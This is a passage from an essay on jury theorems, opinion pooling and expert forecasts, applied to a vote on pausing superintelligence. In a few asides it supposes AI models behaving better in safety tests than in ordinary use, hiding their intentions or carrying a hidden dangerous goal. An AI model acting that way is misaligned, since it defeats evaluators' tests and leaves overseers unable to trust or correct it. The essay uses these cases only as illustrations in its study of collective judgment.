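Parfit's story about miners trapped by rising floodwater has the same structure. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, and each shaft is equally likely. Closing one floodgate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second, closing another does the reverse, and closing a third saves nine wherever they are. Parfit cites a similar case in Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Jackson describes a medical case in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991),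 which the philosopher Fred Feldman retells. A doctor can choose a treatment that is sure to cure a patient but has uncomfortable side effects. Of two other treatments, one would cure the patient without side effects and one would be fatal, but the doctor doesn't know which is which.

In a jury theorem, voters' competence depends on what "correct" means. Voters who wisely choose the slowdown every time have a competence of 1 if it means correct on the evidence, but 0 if it means correct in hindsight. Voters who try to pick the option that will look best in hindsight never choose the slowdown, even though it has the highest expected score.

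Telling voters to choose the option most likely to be best in hindsight doesn't help. If the chance of danger is 60 per cent, that option is stopping, but its expected score is only 6, compared with 9 for the slowdown. The slowdown is the best choice on the evidence whenever the chance of danger is between 10 and 90 per cent. If the slowdown scored 6 instead of 9, that range would narrow to between 40 and 60 per cent.

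The graded standard, which gives each option a value in each state of the world, removes part of the problem. Under this standard, a group that always slows down scores 9, although it never picks the option with the highest value. A group that tries to find the hindsight answer, and is right with probability r, has an expected score of 10 × r, so it does better than the group that always slows down only if r is above 0.9.

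### Why competence and independence are hard to combine

Condorcet's theorem suggests that the majority of a large electorate could easily have a more than 90 per cent chance of being correct. Dietrich argued in 2008 that this conclusion relies on two assumptions that we are never entitled to make together, because "probability" can refer to one particular decision or to a whole class of decisions.

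A single decision, such as whether to pause next January, is made with the evidence and public debate that exist at that time. Dietrich calls things that can influence more than one voter, such as news reports, speeches, and hot weather, common causes. If we hold all of them fixed, the only remaining differences come from private matters such as how well each person slept, and one person's sleep doesn't help predict another person's vote. It is then reasonable to assume that the votes are independent, even if voters have debated each other for months.

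However, competence now means the probability of being right about this particular decision, and nobody can know that it is above one half. An observer might see that most of the evidence suggests AI is safe and predict that each person will vote to proceed with probability 0.9. Each voter's competence is then 0.9 if AI is in fact safe and proceeding is correct, but 0.1 if AI is dangerous. To know which value applies, the observer would already have to know whether AI is dangerous, which would make the vote unnecessary.

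Goodin and Estlund suggest that people might presume their fellow citizens are more likely to be right than wrong. After a 70–30 vote, for example, a charitable person may find it hard to believe that competence is 0.3 rather than 0.7. But they warn against trusting very large majorities. The US Senate passed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorised military action in Vietnam, by about 98 per cent to 2. Goodin and Estlund think the most plausible explanation is that the senators all relied on the same false account from President Johnson. A charitable view of people in general therefore doesn't settle whether they are competent on a particular question, because capable people do badly when someone misleads them.

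The alternative is to treat the decision as drawn at random from a class, such as all criminal trials or all votes on new technology. Competence is then much easier to defend, because most evidence isn't misleading, so people should be right more often than wrong across the class. Dietrich adds that anyone who noticed they were usually wrong could improve by voting against their own judgment.

But the votes are no longer independent, because the quality of the shared evidence varies from one decision to the next. Suppose 80 per cent of problems are easy, and each voter is right about them with probability 0.7. The other 20 per cent come with misleading evidence, and each voter is right about them with probability 0.3. Average competence is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If you learn that ten voters were all wrong about a problem, the evidence was almost certainly misleading, so the next voter's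 probability of being right is only about 0.3.

| Number of voters | Chance of a correct majority if voters were independent at 0.62 | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 101 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 1,001 | almost 1 | 0.80 |

As with the legislatures that were sometimes misled, the majority in a large electorate is right only about as often as the evidence is good, which here is 80 per cent of the time. It is still right much more often than a single voter. In the slowdown example, though, a majority that tried to choose correctly between stopping and proceeding would have an expected score of 8, so the slowdown would be better.

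### When everyone has the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, explain why adding voters stops helping. In Condorcet's model, it is as if every juror had found a new clue at the crime scene. In a real trial, the jurors all hear the same witnesses. The facts of the crime influence the votes only through this shared evidence, and a bigger jury doesn't add to it.

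They distinguish the correct vote, which matches the facts, from the ideal vote, which matches the best possible interpretation of the evidence. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, the ideal vote may be "guilty" even though the correct vote is "not guilty". A juror is competent in their model if the probability of casting the ideal vote is above one half, whatever the evidence is. Jurors must also be independent once the evidence is fixed. Dietrich and List then prove two results about what happens as the jury grows:

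1. The probability that the majority casts the ideal vote tends to 1.
2. The probability that the majority is correct tends to the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

Even a unanimous vote may therefore leave a lot of doubt. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and the evidence points the right way 80 per cent of the time in either case. If ten million people all vote that AI is dangerous, we can be almost certain that the evidence points to danger. But evidence that points to danger is wrong 20 per cent of the time, so the probability of danger is only 80 per cent. Stopping then has an expected score of 8, and the slowdown is still correct on the evidence. If the evidence pointed the right way 95 per cent of the time, stopping would have an expected score of 9.5, and the vote would justify stopping.

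A vote that is far from unanimous can be just as informative as a unanimous one. If each person casts the ideal vote with probability 0.6, a 60–40 majority among millions makes it almost certain which way the evidence points.

Dietrich and List assume that voters are always more likely than not to interpret the evidence well. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) drop this assumption in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*. Their competence-sensitive jury theorem allows voters to do badly on some problems, for any reason that affects them all, provided that they do well at least as often. More exactly, competence must be 0.6 at least as often as it is 0.4, 0.7 at least as often as 0.3, and so on. All voters must be equally competent on each problem, and their votes must be independent once we fix the common causes.

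Under these conditions, larger groups are more reliable, but only up to a limit, which is the chance that the shared evidence and circumstances are helpful plus half the chance that they are neutral. If they are helpful 70 per cent of the time, neutral 10 per cent and misleading 20 per cent, the limit is 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.75. Neutral cases count for half because the majority is then as likely to be wrong as right.

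The requirement about pairs matters because high average competence isn't enough. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, half of all problems are easy, and each voter is right about them with probability 0.99. On the other half, which are hard, each voter is right with probability 0.49. One person chosen at random is right 74 per cent of the time. But a group of 1,001 is right only about 63 per cent of the time, and a group of 10,001 about 51 per cent, because on the hard problems a larger group turns a slight tendency towards error into near-certain error.

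Dietrich and Spiekermann also describe a government that asks economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists can't talk to each other, but they all use the same figures for banks' finances and make the same assumptions about financial markets. If these are wrong, asking more economists won't help. AI experts could have the same problem if they all relied on the same safety tests and AI models behaved better in the tests than in ordinary use.

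The theorem is therefore a strong reason to spend money on better evidence. If better tests cut the share of misleading cases from 20 to 10 per cent, and the rest were helpful, the limit would rise from 0.8 to 0.9. Adding voters could not raise the limit. Public debate can also help, since it may expose a misleading report before people vote.

### Reading "correct" as "justified"

Dietrich suggests another way to defend the optimistic conclusion that very large groups are almost always right, which is to call a decision "correct" when all the available information justifies it. A court that acquits a guilty person for lack of evidence would then be making the correct decision. Misleading evidence wouldn't make a majority wrong, because the majority would only have to work out what the evidence supports.

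This is a sensible standard for judging voters, because it would be unfair to call an electorate incompetent for failing to predict something that nobody could have known. Parfit similarly thinks that we should base blame on subjective wrongness. Hitler's parents acted wrongly in the objective sense when they had a child, but nobody could blame them. However, the standard makes the theorem much less reassuring, because citizens' decision on AI could be almost certainly justified and still kill them.

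The standard also has to specify whose information counts. Suppose each of 1,001 voters has privately run an independent test that has a 60 per cent chance of correctly showing whether AI is dangerous. A voter whose test shows danger should think the chance of danger is 60 per cent, and should vote for the slowdown. A voter whose test shows safety should think the chance is 40 per cent, which is still high enough to justify voting for the slowdown. The slowdown therefore wins unanimously, whatever the tests show.

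The voters could have done better by comparing their results. Each result that shows danger multiplies the odds of danger by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each result that shows safety divides them by 1.5. Six more results showing danger than safety would give odds of 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, a probability of 0.92, which is enough to justify stopping. With 1,001 tests, the difference would almost certainly be much larger than six, either way. The slowdown was therefore correct on each voter's evidence but incorrect on their combined evidence. The vote didn't reveal this because people with opposite results voted the same way.

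Similarly, suppose a company keeps its most worrying test results secret. Proceeding might be correct on the public evidence but incorrect on all the evidence anyone has. Voters can respond only to the public evidence, but a citizen who later discovered the results could reasonably say the country had made the wrong decision.

Two people with the same evidence may also reasonably reach different conclusions. Dietrich notes that people can still disagree after sharing all their information, because they interpret it differently. In the example of the unanimous vote that AI is dangerous, the probability rose to 0.8 because it started at 0.5. The same vote would raise it only to 0.31 for someone who started at 0.1, and to 0.97 for someone who started at 0.9. The first person should favour the slowdown and the second stopping. Dietrich and List assume that every body of evidence has one ideal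 interpretation. If both starting points are reasonable, this assumption fails, and no single option is correct on the evidence.

Working out what the evidence supports is also hard, even if there is only one answer. Voters need a probability and a value for every important outcome of every option. Feldman doubts that judging acts by their expected results instead of their actual ones saves utilitarianism from the complaint that it is impractical. Voters who adopt the evidence standard don't need to see the future, but they may still find the calculation too difficult.

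### The reference class of a first decision on superintelligence

When we say that voters are usually competent, we need to specify the class of decisions, which philosophers call the reference class. People may be right about most yes-or-no questions, and about most questions of guilt, but usually wrong about trials in which a witness seems honest but is lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives such trials as an example of a type of problem on which people are probably incompetent.

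A first decision on whether to allow superintelligence belongs to many classes of decisions. It is a vote on a new technology, like votes on nuclear power. It is also a decision about something no country has built before, and a mistake could be permanent. If AI models might hide their intentions, it resembles a trial in which a witness may be lying.

Suppose the evidence is helpful in 80 per cent of decisions about technology but in only 40 per cent of decisions about things that nobody has experienced, and misleading in the rest. As before, each voter is right with probability 0.7 when the evidence is helpful and 0.3 when it is misleading. The majority in a large group would be right about 80 per cent of the time in the broader class and 40 per cent in the narrower one. In the narrower class, it would do worse than a single voter, who would be right 46 per cent of the time.

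Dietrich recommends using a "natural" class of decisions, one where picking a decision at random represents a realistic or interesting kind of uncertainty. This excludes artificial classes such as "all the questions that this jury gets wrong". The recommendation doesn't help much with superintelligence, since new technologies and unprecedented dangers both seem like natural classes. Unprecedented dangers are the narrower class and describe the decision more closely, but they provide fewer past cases for estimating how well voters do.

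Dietrich's argument that incompetence corrects itself is also weaker here. A weather forecaster who is usually wrong will soon notice and can change methods. People who make an unprecedented decision have no record of similar mistakes to learn from, and if their own mistake caused human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it.

Reference classes are less of a problem for a country choosing a constitution. If it is deciding how to settle hundreds of future questions about AI, the average reliability of majority rule across those questions is what it needs to know. That average is much weaker evidence that one particular vote on superintelligence was correct.

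### Whether anyone finds out

A country that pauses AI development may never learn whether it needed to. If no catastrophe happens, supporters of the pause can say that it worked, and opponents can say that there was never any danger. Criminal convictions are different, because a court may learn years later that the person it convicted was innocent.

Suppose there is an even chance that AI is dangerous. If it is, the chance of a catastrophe over ten years is 50 per cent without a pause and 4 per cent with one. If it isn't, there is no chance of a catastrophe either way. After ten years without a catastrophe, the probability that AI is dangerous falls from 50 to 49 per cent if there was a pause, and to 33 per cent if there wasn't. Proceeding without a pause therefore provides more evidence about whether AI is dangerous, but only because it exposes people to greater risk.

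Other research could provide better evidence. During a pause, scientists might learn how to inspect a model's goals and discover that the old models were harmless. But they might not. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a strong form of underdetermination in which even all future evidence would not settle what is true.

### Checking the voters or checking the result

In *Does this democracy work?*, Richard Beadon Williams (2025) argues that it is no easier to tell whether a vote was reliable than whether the decision was correct. If nobody can tell directly whether a democratic decision was correct, we need to know that the vote was reliable. But to check the vote's reliability, we need to know whether the decision was correct. Williams calls this the "fundamental problem of evaluation" and compares it to that of early chemists, who needed an accurate thermometer to measure the temperature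 of water but had to know the water's temperature to check the thermometer.

Procedure-first solutions are meant to avoid the circularity by establishing that the vote was reliable without looking at the result. The crudest defines the winning option as correct, which supporters of jury theorems already reject. A better one checks whether voters were competent, independent and sincere. Williams objects that a jury theorem only shows what follows if voters meet those conditions. Real elections contain a mixture of good and bad votes, and when voters are only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, a little deception can make the majority unreliable.

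Williams discusses a statistical study of US presidential elections since 1980 by William Berger and Adam Sales, who found that voters usually chose the candidate who was better for economic growth. This is evidence that voters are competent at judging growth, but the candidate who is better for growth may not be better overall. We would need to know which candidates were better overall before we could treat these voters as competent at choosing presidents. Similarly, a public that is good at predicting which AI laws will help the economy may not be good at deciding how much risk to accept for the sake of growth.

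Campaign lies create the same difficulty. Goodin and Spiekermann think false claims may have led British voters to the wrong decision on leaving the European Union in 2016. Williams replies that the lies might have made no difference to the result, or might even have led mistaken voters to the correct option. We can agree that lying makes a vote less reliable without knowing whether the lies changed the result.

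Williams also rejects solutions that start from outcomes. Estlund proposed judging democracies by whether they avoid "primary bads", such as war, famine and genocide, that everyone has reason to avoid. He reasoned that a democracy that does this well probably makes good decisions about other things too. Williams answers that people disagree about which events belong on the list, and that voters may be careful about famine but careless about everything else. The disagreement about the list matters less for AI, because human extinction is as clear a primary bad as any. But we can observe only that a country has avoided extinction so far, and it may have been lucky.

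Williams prefers a coherentist solution, in which we start with fallible judgments about both the process and the result and use each to correct the other. Scientists improved thermometers this way. They began with their own sensations of hot and cold, built instruments that roughly agreed with them, and came to trust the instruments more than the sensations. They used boiling water to set the scale, then discovered that its temperature varied and switched to steam. In politics, experts might judge that an election was reliable and later conclude that it led to a disastrous war. They would then reconsider both judgments.

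Williams admits that this is harder in politics. The public may not trust the experts, who have careers and biases of their own. The experts' conclusions can also change what they are studying, because people who hear that democracy works badly may put less effort into voting well.

A further problem for AI is that a country may decide only once whether to allow superintelligence, whereas scientists could boil water as often as they liked. The method is more promising for smaller decisions that governments make repeatedly, such as which models to license. After a hundred licences, officials could compare the accidents with the arguments that had persuaded them, and improve both their tests and their way of making decisions. This would still not show that they had accepted the right amount of risk because, as Williams points out, people who are correct about the facts may be mistaken about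 values.

### Unknowable answers and missing answers

Williams's circle limits what we can know about democratic decisions, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about whether they are correct, just as the lack of a good thermometer didn't show that water had no temperature.

It is less clear that there is always a fact about what would have happened under a policy that nobody adopted. Suppose a country pauses AI development, and proceeding would have led to a catastrophe only if a certain criminal had decided, by tossing a coin, to steal a new model. Because of the pause, there was no model to steal and the criminal never tossed the coin. Some philosophers think there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. If they are right, the question of whether the pause was correct in hindsight has no determinate answer, even for someone who knows everything that ever happened.

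The pause could still be correct on the evidence. If a catastrophe would be a loss of 200 units and the pause is a loss of 1, a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe is an expected loss of 100, so the country was right to pause.

A question can also have a correct answer in hindsight but none on the evidence. Suppose a finished model either has a hidden goal that makes it dangerous or doesn't, and the scores are the same as in the slowdown example. In hindsight, stopping is correct if the model has the goal, and proceeding is correct if it doesn't. But if the evidence is so thin that any probability of danger from 5 to 95 per cent is reasonable, it doesn't single out one option, because proceeding is best at 5 per cent, the slowdown at 50 and stopping at 95.

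## Pooling probabilities of catastrophe instead of counting votes

A yes-or-no vote on a pause doesn't record how likely each voter thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks the risk is slightly too high and someone who thinks a catastrophe is almost certain each cast one vote. A group could instead ask its members for their credences, or degrees of belief, and pool them by combining them into one probability. It could then compare that probability with the level of risk that would justify a pause.

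Suppose a pause would remove the risk entirely, and a catastrophe would be 10 times as bad as the delay. The pause is then worthwhile if the probability of a catastrophe without it is above 10 per cent. Five people estimate that probability at 1, 1, 1, 40 and 60 per cent. If each votes according to their own estimate, the pause loses by three votes to two. The median estimate is 1 per cent, which also counts against a pause. Both results would be the same if the two highest estimates were 11 per cent or 99 per cent.

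### Two kinds of average

Linear pooling averages the probabilities. If n people give probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and have weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the pooled probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

With equal weights, the five people's average is 103/5 = 20.6 per cent, which favours a pause.

Logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling, averages odds instead. The odds of an event with probability p are o = p/(1 − p), so a probability of 1 per cent means odds of 1/99. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the individual odds:

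o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and the pooled probability is o/(1 + o)

The two worried people have odds of 2/3 and 3/2, which multiply to 1. The pooled odds are therefore the fifth root of (1/99)³, or about 0.063. This gives a pooled probability of about 6 per cent, which counts against a pause.

Logarithmic pooling is very sensitive to probabilities near zero, so one overconfident person can nearly override everyone else. If one of the three sceptics said "one in a million" instead of 1 per cent, the logarithmic pool would fall from 6 to 1 per cent, but the average only from 20.6 to 20.4 per cent. A single answer of exactly zero would make the logarithmic pool zero, provided that nobody else was certain of a catastrophe.

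### What each rule preserves

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List 2014) compares pooling rules by the requirements they meet. Linear pooling meets eventwise independence: the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, regardless of how anyone divides up the other possibilities.

Logarithmic pooling lacks this property. When there are more than two outcomes, it takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome, then scales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two experts agree that the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent but disagree about the likely cause.

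| | AI escapes human control | People misuse AI | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| Second expert | 19% | 1% | 80% |
| Linear pool | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Logarithmic pool | 4.9% | 4.9% | 90.2% |

The linear pool keeps the risk at 20 per cent, but the logarithmic pool lowers it to 9.8 per cent. The logarithmic pool would also have given 20 per cent if the experts had considered only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", so whoever writes the list of outcomes could move the result below the 10 per cent threshold by splitting catastrophe into two causes. The lower figure isn't absurd, because each cause has an expert who strongly doubts it, but it is odd for a group to reject a probability that all its members accept.

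Linear pooling also preserves unanimity, meaning that if everyone has the same probabilities, the group adopts them. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that linear pooling is the only rule with both properties when there are more than two possible outcomes. Each person must have the same weight for every event. This is a drawback, because a biologist may know more about pandemics and a computer scientist more about losing control of AI. Suppose the biologist gives a 10 per cent chance to an AI-designed pandemic and none to loss of control, and the computer scientist does the reverse. If the group adopts each expert's probability on their own subject, it gives each danger 10 per cent. But both experts put the chance of no catastrophe at 90 per cent, so the group must too, and its probabilities add up to 110 per cent.

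Logarithmic pooling has a different advantage, called external Bayesianity. When everyone learns the same evidence, the result is the same whether people update their credences before pooling or the group updates the pooled figure afterwards. For example, if a safety test gives a result that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, everyone should triple their odds, and the pooled odds will then triple too.

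| | Pool before the test | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.6% | 31% | 44% |
| Logarithmic | 6% | 16% | 16% |

Under linear pooling, a company that wanted a low figure could publish the result before the experts reported their credences. Dietrich and List point out that an externally Bayesian rule removes this opportunity for manipulation.

A group can have eventwise independence and external Bayesianity together if it adopts one person's credences, but then it isn't pooling anything. Even more rules lack other attractive properties, such as preserving the experts' agreement that two events are unrelated. Suppose two experts each think that a major cyberattack and a pandemic are unrelated. One gives each event a 10 per cent chance, and so a 1 per cent chance of both. The other gives each event 50 per cent, and so 25 per cent for both. The linear pool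 gives each event 30 per cent and both together 13 per cent. If the events were unrelated, the chance of both would be 9 per cent, so the group believes in a connection that neither expert sees. Logarithmic pooling can also fail to preserve such judgments when the group considers more possibilities than the combinations of these two events.

Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling is defensible as a fair compromise, but not as the best way to use the members' evidence. The right rule for using that evidence depends on whether the members all have the same evidence.

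### When a group should be more confident than its members

Suppose three experts all begin with a credence of 5 per cent in a catastrophe. Each then makes a separate discovery that raises their credence to 20 per cent. Both averages give 20 per cent, but that ignores that there are three discoveries. Each has multiplied the odds by 4.75, so together they raise the odds from 1/19 to 4.75³/19, or about 5.6, and the group's probability should be 85 per cent. If all three experts had read about the same discovery, 20 per cent would be right.

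This method, which Dietrich and List call multiplicative pooling, multiplies probabilities instead of averaging them and adjusts for what people believed at the start. It suits people whose private evidence doesn't overlap. Dietrich and List show that it is the only kind of rule that gives the same result whether one member learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. It doesn't preserve unanimity, as the example of the three experts shows.

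Forecasters sometimes "extremise" a pooled probability by moving it closer to 0 or 1. The example shows when this is justified, and that the pooled figure should move away from people's starting probability rather than away from 50 per cent. A formula that always moved figures below 50 per cent towards zero would make the three experts' estimate worse. Moving towards zero would be right if they had started at 50 per cent and separate evidence had lowered each of them to 20 per cent, because their combined evidence would then support a probability of about 1.5 per cent.

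The result for the five people who disagree about a pause depends heavily on their starting credence. The table assumes that they all started with the same credence and then learned entirely different things.

| Shared starting credence | Pooled probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 3% | 53% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 0.0001% |

If the members started at 3 per cent, the sceptics found only weak evidence of safety and the other two found strong evidence of danger. If they started at 10 per cent, the sceptics' evidence was much stronger. The members' final credences are the same in every row, so the group can't work out what its evidence supports without also knowing the credences they started from.

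In principle, someone could treat each person's credence as a piece of evidence and update on all of them. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, describe restrictive conditions under which this ideal method gives the same result as geometric pooling. Updating this way generally requires judging how reliable each person is and how much their evidence overlaps, and people may dispute those judgments as much as the original question. AI experts read many of the same papers but also know things their colleagues don't, so their evidence is neither identical nor entirely separate.

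### What pooling needs in place of competence

Majority voting can be a special case of multiplicative pooling. Suppose danger and safety are equally likely at first, and each person's private evidence leads to a credence in danger of either 60 or 40 per cent. Multiplying the odds gives a probability of danger above one half exactly when more people say 60 than 40. A majority vote is therefore enough if the group only wants to know whether danger or safety is more likely.

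A vote loses information when some people have much better evidence than others. If one person is 99 per cent confident that AI is dangerous and two are 40 per cent confident, the majority thinks AI is safe. Multiplying their odds gives 99 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 44, or a 98 per cent probability of danger. Pooling improves on the vote here only if the first person has good reason to be so confident.

Jury theorems require competent voters, whereas pooling requires people whose credences are informative and well calibrated. A person is well calibrated if about 10 per cent of the events they give a 10 per cent chance happen, and likewise for other credences. Someone who gives an event a 5 per cent chance may be an excellent forecaster even if it occurs, but a voter who said it wouldn't occur is wrong.

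Whatever the members' ability, a linear pool also gets a better Brier score than its members get on average, provided they disagree. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a catastrophe happens, the five people's average score is 0.69, and the linear pool's is 0.794² = 0.63. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.10 and 0.04. By contrast, when voters are usually wrong, their majority tends to do worse than a single voter. But if no catastrophe happens, the pool still does much worse than the three sceptics, and if everyone greatly exaggerates the risk, so will the pool.

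Computer scientists have extended Condorcet's theorem to belief fusion, which combines information from several sources, such as people or sensors, into one account of the world. Karge and Rudolph's *The More the Worst-Case-Merrier* proves a version in which each source can approve any number of possible states of the world, and the state with the most approvals wins. The sources must be independent given the true state. On average, they must also be more likely to approve the true state than any other, by a margin that doesn't shrink as the group grows. The chance of identifying the true state then tends to 1 as more sources are added.

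This allows for some incompetent or even malicious sources. Suppose 70 per cent of sources approve the true state with probability 0.8 and each false one with probability 0.5, while the other 30 per cent are liars who approve the true state with probability 0.2 and each false one with probability 0.6. The average is 0.62 for the true state and 0.53 for each false one, so a large enough group will find the truth. However, Karge and Rudolph show that, whatever the size of the group, adding members can fail to improve the result.

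Their theorem still assumes that the true state is on the list. It is also less useful for assessing unlikely disasters than for identifying what has already happened. If everyone thinks there is a 12 per cent chance of a catastrophe, they may all approve only "no catastrophe", even though 12 per cent is enough to justify the pause in the example.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

The gap between the five people's median and mean also appears in real surveys. In the late-2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median as 5 per cent and their mean as 16.2 per cent. If a pause were worthwhile only above 10 per cent, the mean would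 justify one but the median would not. Changing the question's wording also raised the share who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction from 38 to 51 per cent, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

A forecasting tournament the year before, held from June to October 2022, compared specialists with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20 per cent for specialists and 9 per cent for superforecasters.

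Discussion did little to narrow the gap. Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. In 2023 the organisers tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After eight weeks, the worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The disagreement survived so much sharing of evidence that private evidence can't explain much of it, so multiplicative pooling would be hard to justify here. A linear pool of 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent is about 10 per cent, and a logarithmic pool is 1.7 per cent.

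More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up to question the same experts repeatedly over three years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round from May and June 2026, in which an AI catastrophe meant AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. Experts gave separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030.

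| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Much of the disagreement about risk may therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. If these were the only two scenarios, someone who accepted both medians for 2100 and gave rapid progress an 80 per cent chance would put the total risk at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 per cent. Someone who gave it a 20 per cent chance would put the total at 3.6 per cent.

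In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply revised its forecasts towards faster AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts concern AI capabilities rather than catastrophe, but Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align such systems and call for an urgent pause or substantial slowdown.

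Other groups give very different figures for risk. The audience at a Harvard event on AI gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before it began, though people who attend such an event are not a random sample. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users' mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent in March 2026, with about 3 percentage points attributed to AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the 2023 survey's question. Counting these answers as 241 separate opinions would be a mistake, because developers train their models on much of the same text, which may include the survey's results.

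A group could give more weight to people who understand the subject, but it would have to decide who they are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Learning about safety may reveal real dangers, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study it. Only the first explanation supports giving safety specialists more weight.

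Even if experts agreed completely, a lot of uncertainty would remain. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that differences between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts across all questions. The other half was each expert's own uncertainty.

### Why extinction forecasts are hard to score

People usually judge forecasters by comparing many predictions with what happened, and this works for AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave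 AI advances that later occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, while specialists gave them 24.6 per cent. That comparison should also include advances that didn't occur, because someone who gave every advance a probability of 100 per cent would score perfectly on those that did.

Enthusiasts make mistakes too. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had reached about 65 per cent of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. But by November their most aggressive model had also given less than a 4 per cent chance to the AI-driven speed-up they now believe is under way.

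Extinction can't produce a record like this, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts. As long as people survive, the forecasters who gave the lowest probabilities have the best scores. This also removes the usual incentive to be honest. Someone who believes the risk is 20 per cent normally gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 20 per cent. But if forecasters can win or lose a prize only when humanity survives, their best answer is zero, whatever they believe.

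Organisers can instead ask people to predict what other forecasters will say, and check those predictions immediately. But expecting 30 per cent of a panel to say that progress was rapid is different from giving rapid progress a 30 per cent chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction for an error involving a question of this kind.

Smaller disasters are better tests of forecasting skill. LEAP also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 70, so superforecasters are not less worried than experts about every kind of harm. Smaller disasters could show who is good at predicting accidents, but not necessarily who can predict whether an accident will grow into a catastrophe.

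AI models may help, since they can answer far more questions than people can. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* announced a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by several leading models, which do their own research and update their forecasts weekly. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. It is still unclear how well they do on unusual questions, including what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy.

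Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that probabilities of extinction sound scientific but have no data behind them. It is true that nobody can calculate these figures from past extinctions caused by AI, and a precise number can hide how little its author knows. But a government that lets development continue is acting as if the risk is low enough, even if it refuses to give a number.

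### From a probability to a decision

A question about whether something will happen by a certain date has a correct answer if its terms are precise. "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" is too vague, but LEAP's version specifies a death toll and a period. Dates are easily misreported. Shendruk quotes an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10 per cent "within the next decade", but then describes this as a forecast for 2030, when ten years from that statement would be 2036.

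Precise terms can also exclude events that people care about. LEAP asked when the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

An overall forecast of catastrophe can also differ from the risk without a pause. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent without a pause and 4 per cent with one, and forecasters think there is a 75 per cent chance of a pause. Their overall forecast is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 20 = 8 per cent. A government that mistook that 8 per cent for the risk without a pause might reject the pause, even though the figure is low mainly because forecasters expected one.

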